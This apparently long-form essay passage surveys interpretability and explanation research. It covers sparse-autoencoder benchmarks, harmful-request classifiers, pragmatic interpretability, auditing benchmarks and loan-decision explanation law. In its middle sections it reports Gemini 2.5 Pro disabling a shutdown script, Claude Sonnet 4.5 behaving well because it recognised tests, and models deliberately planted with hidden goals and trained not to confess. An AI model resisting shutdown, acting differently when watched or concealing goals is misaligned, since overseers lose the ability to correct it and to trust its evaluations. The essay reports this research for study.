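For some time, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by the two terms of their training objective, which resembles testing an attribution method by its own axioms. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead used tasks outside that objective. It took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' features.

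One task was to detect whether a text contains the concept. The other was to steer the model, by changing its activations as it generates an answer, so that the concept appears in the answer. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes it 0.

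| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
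| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not applicable |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations for texts with a concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples (Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept), while an autoencoder trains without labels. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the autoencoder's best feature, detection improved greatly but steering did not. Simply prompting the model to mention the concept steered it far better than either method.

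The detection results are less informative than they look, because counting words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model. The paper also nearly fits the pattern Freiesleben and König criticized, in which researchers present a new method that wins on a benchmark they created. ReFT-r1 was the best of the methods that steer by adding a direction to the activations, but it lost to prompting, as Wu and colleagues state in their abstract.

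Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They thought the features might have poor labels, so they relabelled them by checking which features were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". With the new labels, steering on several of the forums was about as good as AxBench's LoRA result, though still worse than prompting. But they first removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches from each forum. The results show that an autoencoder contains some good features for steering, but not that it will have one for whatever concept a user has in mind. Finding the good ones also took labelled data.

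They also point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but someone who only wants a poem about baseball can prompt the model for one.

### A prediction about harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task that would be obviously useful to a company, detecting when people ask its chatbot for help with something harmful. They wrote in 2025 that they had expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

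They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as repeat it in capital letters. The test prompts used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not appear in the training prompts.

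The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. On the same scale as the detection scores above, it scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

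Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Part of the reason is that the autoencoder's training objective, reconstruction error, treats every loss of information alike. The autoencoder can therefore lose what distinguishes a harmful request if that adds little to the total error.

The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 ICML paper, reports that simple baselines can also find such accidental patterns, and that adding autoencoders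 to a set of baselines brought no consistent improvement.

Smith and colleagues made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed part of their reasoning. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe in their experiment, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. He seems right about the experiment. But he also thinks that when a plain classifier does the job, people should conclude that interpretability in general is less necessary than they believed, which is about as discouraging for the field. Smith and colleagues replied that they had not relied on this experiment alone. The technique had failed several other practical tests, and they thought successes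 should be easier to find if it were really good.

### Goals before methods

In late 2025 the same team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not say what a lower error would let anyone do.

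The post argues that researchers should start from a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and choose a measurable task on present models that tracks it. They need this "proxy task" because the real goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. The post also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction had priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

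The post's main example does involve internals, and comes from a pre-release check. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. A developer who relied on the original result would have thought the model safer than it was. The direction might also represent something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team considers this unlikely but thinks researchers should check for it. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than the simple direction.

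This is close to Freiesleben and König's demand that every explanation method have a purpose, and some people in the field dislike it for that reason. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They think the field now has too much, but this is their impression and they offer no count.

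*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that studying internals takes more effort than prompting, so if both are judged by the same metric, the research that continues will be whatever scored well, whether or not it led to any understanding. This could happen if every task were like steering a model towards baseball. But the post also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as using a hypothesis to predict what a change to the network will do and then making the change. A bigger danger, which the post also raises, is a task that resembles the goal only superficially. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test in which every lying model writes that.

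### Looking for a planted flaw

Audits can test understanding directly. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it. The question was clear and somebody knew the answer, which is rare in explanation research. But the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, and Marks later acknowledged that simply searching it by meaning worked well.

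Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of the Llama 3.3 model. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess produced 56 models. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

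With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. In this tool, a helper model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than chat. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

Tools that use a model's internals did help with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had trained in the behaviour using documents that described it, and had used the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. An auditor of a real model would not know how an unwanted behaviour got there, so it is hard to say which result better predicts how much the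 tools would help.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could fail to use good evidence well after a tool turned it up. The investigator sometimes ignored the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn what it saw into a hypothesis. Kaur and colleagues had seen data scientists struggle in similar ways with SHAP charts. The benchmark cannot rule out that a human expert would get more out of a sparse autoencoder than Haiku did. But it specifies who uses the explanation, for what, and what counts as success, which most papers that follow the recipe do not.

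### Does science need a user?

Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey counted many papers of this kind, write that they mainly criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, not research on model internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically. This exemption depends on the research's goal rather than its method, since their abstract lists sparse autoencoders among the techniques whose explanations rarely influence real work.

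Much of the research on the insides of language models would not meet the standards proposed for explanation research. A paper that opens with the danger of deceptive AI and then reports a lower reconstruction error implies that its result will help developers and the public. Under Chamoun and colleagues' rule, its framing would be vague unless it discussed how. Guo and colleagues are stricter: they test whether an explanation improves a decision, and they apply that test to mechanistic interpretability as well.

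Papers that qualify for the exemption can reasonably go without a user, but they still need evidence that they are right about the network. For example, other researchers can test a claim about how a model completes "A B A B A" by altering the components that supposedly produce the completion.

A claim to have found a model's features is harder to defend as pure science. Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists inside a model. If it doesn't, researchers need a purpose for the features in order to choose between sets. In the mortgage example, both sets rebuild the activations perfectly, so the reconstruction error cannot show which is correct, but an experiment might. If changing the first number in the activation altered the model's answers about both car loans and mortgages, that would be evidence that the model uses a general concept of a loan, which set A describes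 but set B does not, even though set B has the lower penalty.

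## What the usual definition leaves out

Some research on how models work internally doesn't need to consider a user, but a method meant for loan applicants, loan officers or regulators does. Hancox-Li and Kumar complained that the usual problem definition mostly leaves out social context. "Social context" is too broad to test, so it helps to ask who is made worse off by particular omissions.

### "Increase your income"

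A refused loan applicant may want to know what to do next. Counterfactual explanations, such as "With half the debt, you would have got the loan", are supposed to show her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defined the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes her data as little as possible. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) worked out what has to be true for such advice to help. Their criticism also applies to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, because both kinds of explanation pick out a few features and withhold the rest.

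The first assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that uses only income and length of employment. To put numbers on their example, suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns $45,000 and has been in his job for two years has 55 points, so the explanation for his rejection is that he needs $5,000 more in income.

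| What he does | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45,000 | 2 | 55 |
| Takes a better-paid job | $52,000 | 0 | 52 |
| Stays six months and gets a small raise | $47,500 | 2.5 | 60 |

If he takes the better-paid job, he exceeds the recommended income but ends up further from a loan. If he stays in his current job, half the recommended increase is enough. Nobody told him that length of employment counted, so he had no reason to preserve it. The 2017 paper anticipated part of this problem and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. But that requires knowing how one affects the other, which a table of past borrowers may not show.

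The second assumption concerns the meaning of "as little as possible". To compare dollars with years, a program needs a common scale, and most researchers use a distance of this kind:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here *x* is the applicant's record, *x′* is the altered record, and MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which measures how much that feature varies among past borrowers. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another's makes it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job for another year. The first lender's program counts $8,000 as 1.6 years, so it recommends staying. The second counts it as 0.8 years, so it recommends earning more. Neither scale reflects how hard the two changes would be for her.

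Barocas and colleagues also point out that an explanation leaves out the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance should probably not stay in their current job to improve their chances of a loan. Anyone following the advice also has to assume that the model will stay the same while they act on it, and that going further in the recommended direction never hurts. But a model could score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more. Lenders also decide on interest rates as well as on whether to lend, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a cheaper one was possible. The lender chooses which loan the explanation is about, and could choose the most profitable one.

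A lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting all that would be what Barocas and colleagues call "a privacy disaster". People do tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in the client's interest. The lender could instead let applicants try out changes, but it may refuse because they could reconstruct the model with enough tries.

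Barocas and colleagues argue from examples and do not count borrowers who followed bad advice, so the size of the problem is unknown. Even without a count, their job-change example shows that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still lead a person who follows it to a second refusal.

### Inside the company

Few applicants were getting such explanations when Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 of them were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. At the other interviewees' organisations, the users were mostly engineers checking and debugging their own models.

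The study describes eight uses in detail. In five, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to the person the decision was about. The only counterfactual explanations on the list were for a model concerned with access to Medicare, and they also went to engineers. For the loan officers, risk analysts and moderators, the organisations judged explanations by completeness, but an explanation can pass that test even if it credits the wrong features.

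Interviewees said explanations were kept in-house because they often contradicted the organisation's own experts, some took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could leak private data. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist said that managers had promoted explainability heavily. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, a 2020 workshop paper, also reports that explanations were not reaching outsiders, but it relies on earlier work by Bhatt and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Most of the organisations with deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, and were probably more interested in explaining themselves than the average company.

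A more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covered 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users, and the same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Twenty wanted explanations to increase trust, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Four had run a user study.

Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. If so, that proportion is too high, and the difficulties may be more common than the survey suggests.

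### What colleagues did with the same advice

A loan officer with a score and a chart still does not know what her colleagues do with such scores. They may routinely overrule the model for seasonal workers, for example. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of information social transparency. In the study's workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies said they wanted to know who had done what with the AI's earlier recommendations, when, and why.

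The researchers then drew a mock-up and showed it to 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Each participant played a salesperson pricing software for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the features behind its recommendation. Participants named a price and rated their confidence out of 10. Next they saw how three colleagues had responded to the AI's earlier recommendations, whether each sale had succeeded, and a comment from each colleague. One colleague, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer. Participants then named a price again.

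| | With the AI's explanation | After also seeing colleagues' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price. Of the four kinds of information, they ranked what had happened and why well above who and when. They explained that a model has no access to information about a client's loyalties or an internal project that affects the client's budget.

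The study provides stronger evidence of what people wanted to know than of whether knowing it helped them. It had no control group and no correct price, the researchers made up the colleagues' decisions, and they say they did not design the study to measure that effect. The fall in the standard deviation suggests that participants copied their colleagues as well as learning from them. If the director's discount was a mistake, most participants repeated it. One participant liked having a colleague who had made the same choice because "it distributes the risk", which is a reason to feel safer but not evidence of a better decision. The same participant worried that some employers would use the records to monitor their staff.

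Social transparency works without opening or changing the model, which *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) presents as an advantage. It also means that the records show how people use the model but don't explain its scores. A loan officer could learn from them that colleagues overrule the model for seasonal workers without learning why it gives those workers bad scores. She needs both to explain a refusal, and the usual definition covers only the explanation of the score.

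### Why the costs were lower

In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that some outputs of machine-learning models need what they call a socio-structural explanation, because institutions, norms and inequalities around the model help produce them. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance that only one student in the class will get an A. Mary writes an original and thoughtful paper and gets it. The quality of her paper does not fully explain her grade, because several students could have written thoughtful papers. She got the A because hers was the best and the teacher allowed only one.

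Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get scarce extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had to be much sicker than White patients to get the same risk score. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs and treated them as a measure of need, but care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute this cost difference to unequal access to care and other long-standing inequalities.

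A simplified version shows how much a feature attribution would reveal. Suppose the model predicts that each patient will cost as much next year as last year. The average patient costs $5,000, and patients with predicted costs above $7,000 get extra care. The hospital records race, but the model does not use it. The attribution method fills in missing features independently.

| | White patient | Black patient |
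|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Last year's costs | $7,800 | $6,000 |
| Predicted costs | $7,800 | $6,000 |
| Attribution to last year's costs | +$2,800 | +$1,000 |
| Attribution to race | 0 | 0 |
| Extra care | Yes | No |

The attributions are exactly right about the model and satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. They show that the second patient scored lower because her care had cost less, and a doctor could easily conclude that she was healthier. The zero for race looks reassuring. Correlated replacement would give race a nonzero attribution, which might make someone suspicious, but it would not show that the hospital was predicting the wrong thing. A more accurate model would not help either, because even a model that predicted costs perfectly could send care to the wrong patients.

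An attribution could still provide a clue. Someone who knows how American healthcare works might see that costs dominate the score and ask whether costs are a fair measure of need. To find out, she would have to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score, using records that the explanation method doesn't take as input.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's explanation combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that patients' medical costs were a bad substitute for their medical need. Comparing the model's scores with patients' illness establishes this, and it is enough to justify choosing a new target. The second is that a history of exclusion kept Black patients' costs low. This explains why the same error is likely wherever a model learns from medical spending, and why changing one model will not get anyone better care elsewhere. But Smart and Kasirzadeh say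 little about how to check such an explanation, and two analysts could trace the same gap in costs to different causes. They acknowledge that these explanations require sociological knowledge that many machine-learning practitioners lack, and that they are not useful in every situation.

### Ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer called CK in the court papers. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

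A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, and the value she had received for each factor. The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

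The Court of Justice said that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the objections of Barocas and colleagues matter less here because the Court's main purpose is to let people contest decisions. If CK learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could object to the use of her address even if she couldn't move.

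In her case, the agency's account apparently did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, and no metric for explanation methods would have caught the mismatch. An explanation can be faithful to one calculation while the company relies on another, and only someone with access to both can tell. The Court therefore required the agency to explain how it had reached the result it actually used.

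Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. The GDPR's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 (reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. Systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*, so a loan applicant would still have this right if a loan officer was involved in the decision. The person affected can ask what role the system played in the decision procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

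| What a refused applicant can ask for | What a feature attribution provides |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the lender used (data protection regulation) | Part of the answer, since a share of zero does not prove that the model ignored a feature |
| The procedure and principles applied (data protection regulation) | Very little, since it omits the lending limit and the reason for predicting default |
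| How far different data would have changed the result (the Court's example) | No reliable answer, though running the model again would provide one |
| The AI system's role in the decision (Article 86) | Nothing |
| The main elements of the decision (Article 86) | The model's part, but not the loan officer's reasons |

Günther and colleagues doubted that current explanation methods could satisfy the AI Act, because the methods reveal too little about the model. Based on the table, a simpler difficulty seems to be that much of what the Act requires is not about the model.

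It is less clear whether applicants can already use Article 86. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its original start date as 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date has not changed, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system has that status until December 2027, so applicants have no claim under Article 86 before then.

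### Five traps

These omissions all involve abstraction, the habit of ignoring details so that a solution works in many places. In a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued that this habit gets computer scientists into trouble, and they described five traps. Ehsan and colleagues list these traps to argue for a wider view of explanation. All five have counterparts in the cases above or earlier in the field's history.

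| Trap | The mistake | An example from explanation research |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Studying too small a part of the system | Measuring the distance between two records without asking what the change would cost the applicant |
| Portability | Assuming that a tool suits every setting | Using the same package for loans, tumours and house prices |
| Formalism | Replacing a disputed social idea with a formula | Letting four axioms define what contributed to a refusal |
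| Ripple effect | Forgetting that people respond to the tool | Giving advice that changes how borrowers behave, so that the lender retrains the model and the advice expires |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | Improving the attributions for a model that predicts costs when patients need care |

Barocas, Selbst and their colleagues use the first example. The others apply the same idea, and some cases fit more than one trap.

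Selbst and colleagues advise researchers to widen the boundary until it includes the relevant social factors. Researchers must then decide where to stop, because the loan officer's reasons depend on the bank's policy, which depends on its regulators and investors, and no paper can cover them all. Every useful model leaves something out, so an omission is not necessarily a mistake. A reasonable test is whether the missing fact would change what the recipient ought to conclude or do. The job-seeker's length of employment would, and so would the difference between a patient's costs and her needs. The bank's investors probably would not, at least for an applicant who wants to know about her own refusal.

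### Whose job is it?

A researcher could accept all of this and still call it somebody else's work. Managers set lending limits, courts decide what companies owe their customers, and social scientists study why some patients get less care. On this view, a researcher who divides a prediction among its features has solved one part of a large problem and should leave the rest to people with the right training.

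Several of the cases support this view. CK needed a court, and a better attribution method would not have helped her. The evidence against the hospital algorithm came from medical records, not an explanation of its scores. Barocas and colleagues show that a lender who tried to fit an explanation to an applicant's whole life would have to pry into the applicant's private affairs. If most machine-learning researchers lack the knowledge for socio-structural explanations, as Smart and Kasirzadeh suggest, they might produce bad ones.

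However, dividing the work requires someone to take over where the researcher stops. The companies that Bhatt and colleagues studied often could not say what they wanted explanations for, and almost half of the practitioners in the newer survey struggled to explain results to the people who would use them. A bank's managers and lawyers may not know that someone had to choose the baseline for their charts.

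Some of the social questions also arise inside the method, where only the researcher can answer them. A program that searches for the smallest change to an applicant's record needs a rule for how many dollars count as much as one year. If the researcher doesn't set that rule deliberately, the formula derives it from the training data, and the applicant is told to wait a year when she could have asked for more hours at work. A judge or a bank manager cannot correct that choice without knowing that it exists.

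This requires less of researchers than the objection implies. Someone who designs an attribution method doesn't have to study hospital access or lending policy, but she can leave the exchange rate where a lender or regulator can see and change it, and she can write down which questions can't be answered from her numbers. Researchers who promise to help refused applicants understand or contest a decision have taken on more. The decision includes the bank's limit and the loan officer's judgement, so they can't leave those to somebody else and still claim to have explained it.

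## Proposals for redefining the problem

When researchers promise more than their methods deliver, most proposals for redefining explanation research would have them either address more of the problem or state exactly which part they solve. Hancox-Li and Kumar think the usual definition is too narrow and want it to include the people and institutions around a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who consider that definition too vague, want it to be precise enough to make claims falsifiable.

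A definition of the problem can be too narrow or too vague without being both. "Find *n* attributions that satisfy these axioms" is precise but leaves out most of what a refused loan applicant wants to know. "Help the applicant understand the decision" covers her whole situation, but it gives two researchers no way to tell which of them has succeeded.

### Five questions for a paper

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers on explanation:

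1. Does the paper precisely define what it wants to explain, given the intended use and users?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Does it test the explanations in that setting, with people?

Each paper chooses its own subject and audience, and it succeeds if its claims survive tests suited to both. The researchers admit that there may be no single paper that meets all five points on the checklist, but they cite existing work that meets each one. They also want reviewers to treat a good problem definition or evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Otherwise, authors would have little reason to follow the checklist.

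The 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients would get a mixed result:

| Question | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Precise definition | Partly: it is formal, but the axioms do not depend on who wants the attributions or why |
| Refutable claim | Partly: no experiment could refute the theorems, but anyone could check the fault in the chemistry network |
| Faithfulness test | No: the researchers mostly checked that the attributions looked sensible |
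| Concrete use | Yes: debugging networks |
| Test in that setting | Barely: the researchers did the debugging themselves |

The checklist would make such gaps easy to see, but it can't show that a paper's aim is the right one. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their explicit objective, but the example of dollars and years in a job showed that an explicit objective can still misdirect an applicant. A field could also satisfy every item on the checklist by serving only engineers.

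The most useful research this redefinition makes possible is probably on automatic scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues would let researchers use a score for a particular task once experiments had shown that it predicts how well people do that task. Other teams could then use the score to test new methods with less effort. The early evidence is discouraging, since the study of fraud analysts found that standard scores did not even predict how clear an explanation seemed.

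Some people would rather keep producing methods, because a rough tool may help somebody now, while foundations take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that clear goals would prevent wasted effort in the long run. That seems likely, but most practitioners in their own survey already thought explanations helped them, so waiting has drawbacks too.

### What would happen if she earned more?

Karimi proposes making the problem more precise by treating requests for explanation as causal questions. He sorts them into questions about data ("Why are most successful applicants male?"), about how a model works, and about a single decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"). He would answer them with a structural causal model, which has an equation showing what determines each variable and a probability distribution for outside influences.

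Suppose the bank calculates an applicant's risk, in per cent, from her debts *D* and income *I*, both in thousands of dollars:

$$R = 80 + D - I$$

The refused woman earns $40,000 and owes $30,000, so her risk is 70%. Suppose the bank's limit is 55%. A program that changes only the income on her form will find that $55,000 is enough. But people who earn more may also borrow more, for instance to buy a car for a second job. Suppose that for applicants like her

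$$D = 0.5\,I + U$$

where *U* stands for everything else that affects a person's debts. The causal answer then takes three steps:

1. Work out *U* from her present situation. Her debts of 30 equal 20 plus *U*, so *U* is 10.
2. Change her income and keep *U* at 10.
3. Recalculate her debts, and then her risk.

At an income of $55,000 her debts rise to $37,500 and her risk is 62.5%, so the bank refuses her again. She needs $70,000.

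The bank can answer questions about the first equation by running its model, but it would have to study borrowers to learn the second, which describes the world. Karimi therefore wants more research on discovering causal relations and on finding concepts at a level of detail that suits the person asking.

Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives. His proof that only this model can answer all six of his question types also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of them. Given both, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Karimi defends the result as an ideal, like the best possible classifier, which researchers approximate but never have. One weakness of this comparison is that researchers can tell whether a classifier is improving by measuring its accuracy on new cases, but they can't directly measure how far they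 are from an unknown causal model.

Karimi acknowledges that hidden common causes can mislead the analysis and that even unlimited data may fit several causal models. He accepts that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. He also reports the objection that questions such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?" are hard to express in causal models. An applicant who thinks she was unfairly refused is asking a similar question.

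### What a scan is worth

Guo and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Their framework requires a list of possible actions and states of the world, a utility for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state.

Their main example is a physician deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one is worth a constant *ε*, which they set to 0.5 for the demonstration. The physician should therefore order a biopsy when the chance of disease is above 50%.

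The value of some information *v*, such as a scan, is the difference between the best average result with it and the best without it:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* the true state and *u* the utility. With the scan, the physician can choose the best action for each patient instead of having to treat everyone the same way.

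In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 40 have suspicious scans, and 32 of them are ill. The other 60 have clear scans, and 6 of them are ill.

| Policy | Calculation | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for everyone | 38 ill patients out of 100 | 0.38 |
| Biopsy for nobody | 0.5 for each patient | 0.50 |
| Biopsy for those with suspicious scans | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.62 |

The best policy without scans scores 0.50, so the scans add 0.12, raising the score by about a quarter. These patients are invented to match an estimate by Guo and colleagues from real hospital records and chest X-rays, where the gain was also about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score without information.

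The 0.12 is the most that anyone could gain from using the patients' information perfectly. It depends on the task, so it would be the same for SHAP, LIME or any other explanation of these predictions. Guo and colleagues calculate it first because a researcher who finds almost nothing to gain can choose a different task before recruiting anyone. They also measure how much a physician who saw nothing else could gain from each of four kinds of explanation. Similar past cases give a larger gain than LIME or SHAP, but all four gains are much smaller than 0.12.

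### Nothing new for a perfect reasoner

An explanation of this type adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, but Bayes' rule is enough to show why. A fixed procedure computes the explanation *z* from the inputs *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. Anyone who knows *x* and *ŷ* can therefore work out *z* with certainty, whether or not the patient is ill:

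$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=\frac{p(z\mid x,\hat y,s)\;p(s\mid x,\hat y)}{p(z\mid x,\hat y)}=p(s\mid x,\hat y)$$

Both probabilities of *z* equal 1, so they cancel. The chance of disease and the best action are therefore the same with or without the explanation. If the reasoner has all the model's inputs, even the prediction adds no information.

The ideal reasoner takes in every pixel of an X-ray and knows exactly how often each pattern occurs with disease. Physicians can't do this, but an explanation can help them by drawing attention to something they would have missed or by making the odds easier to work out. Researchers who offer explanations are therefore assuming a particular human limitation, and the proof gives them a reason to specify it.

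Guo and colleagues estimate how much help could still improve people's decisions by comparing the attainable gain with what their unaided decisions already capture. In the biopsy example, unaided decisions captured almost none of the attainable gain of 0.12. This is weak evidence about physicians, because the researchers inferred the "human" decisions from radiology reports with a rule-based program.

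The reanalysis covers two earlier experiments with real participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and without help they captured only about a fifth of the attainable gain. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with LIME. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed on their own, and their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

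Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the second result. They made this claim after the fact, about only two experiments, so it needs a proper test. A researcher could test it cheaply by collecting decisions without explanations before paying for the full study.

### When nobody has the right answer

The framework only works if somebody can define the true state, and estimating anything requires records in which that state is known. This is reasonable for biopsies. It is much harder for a woman who contests her refusal, because the "state" could be several things:

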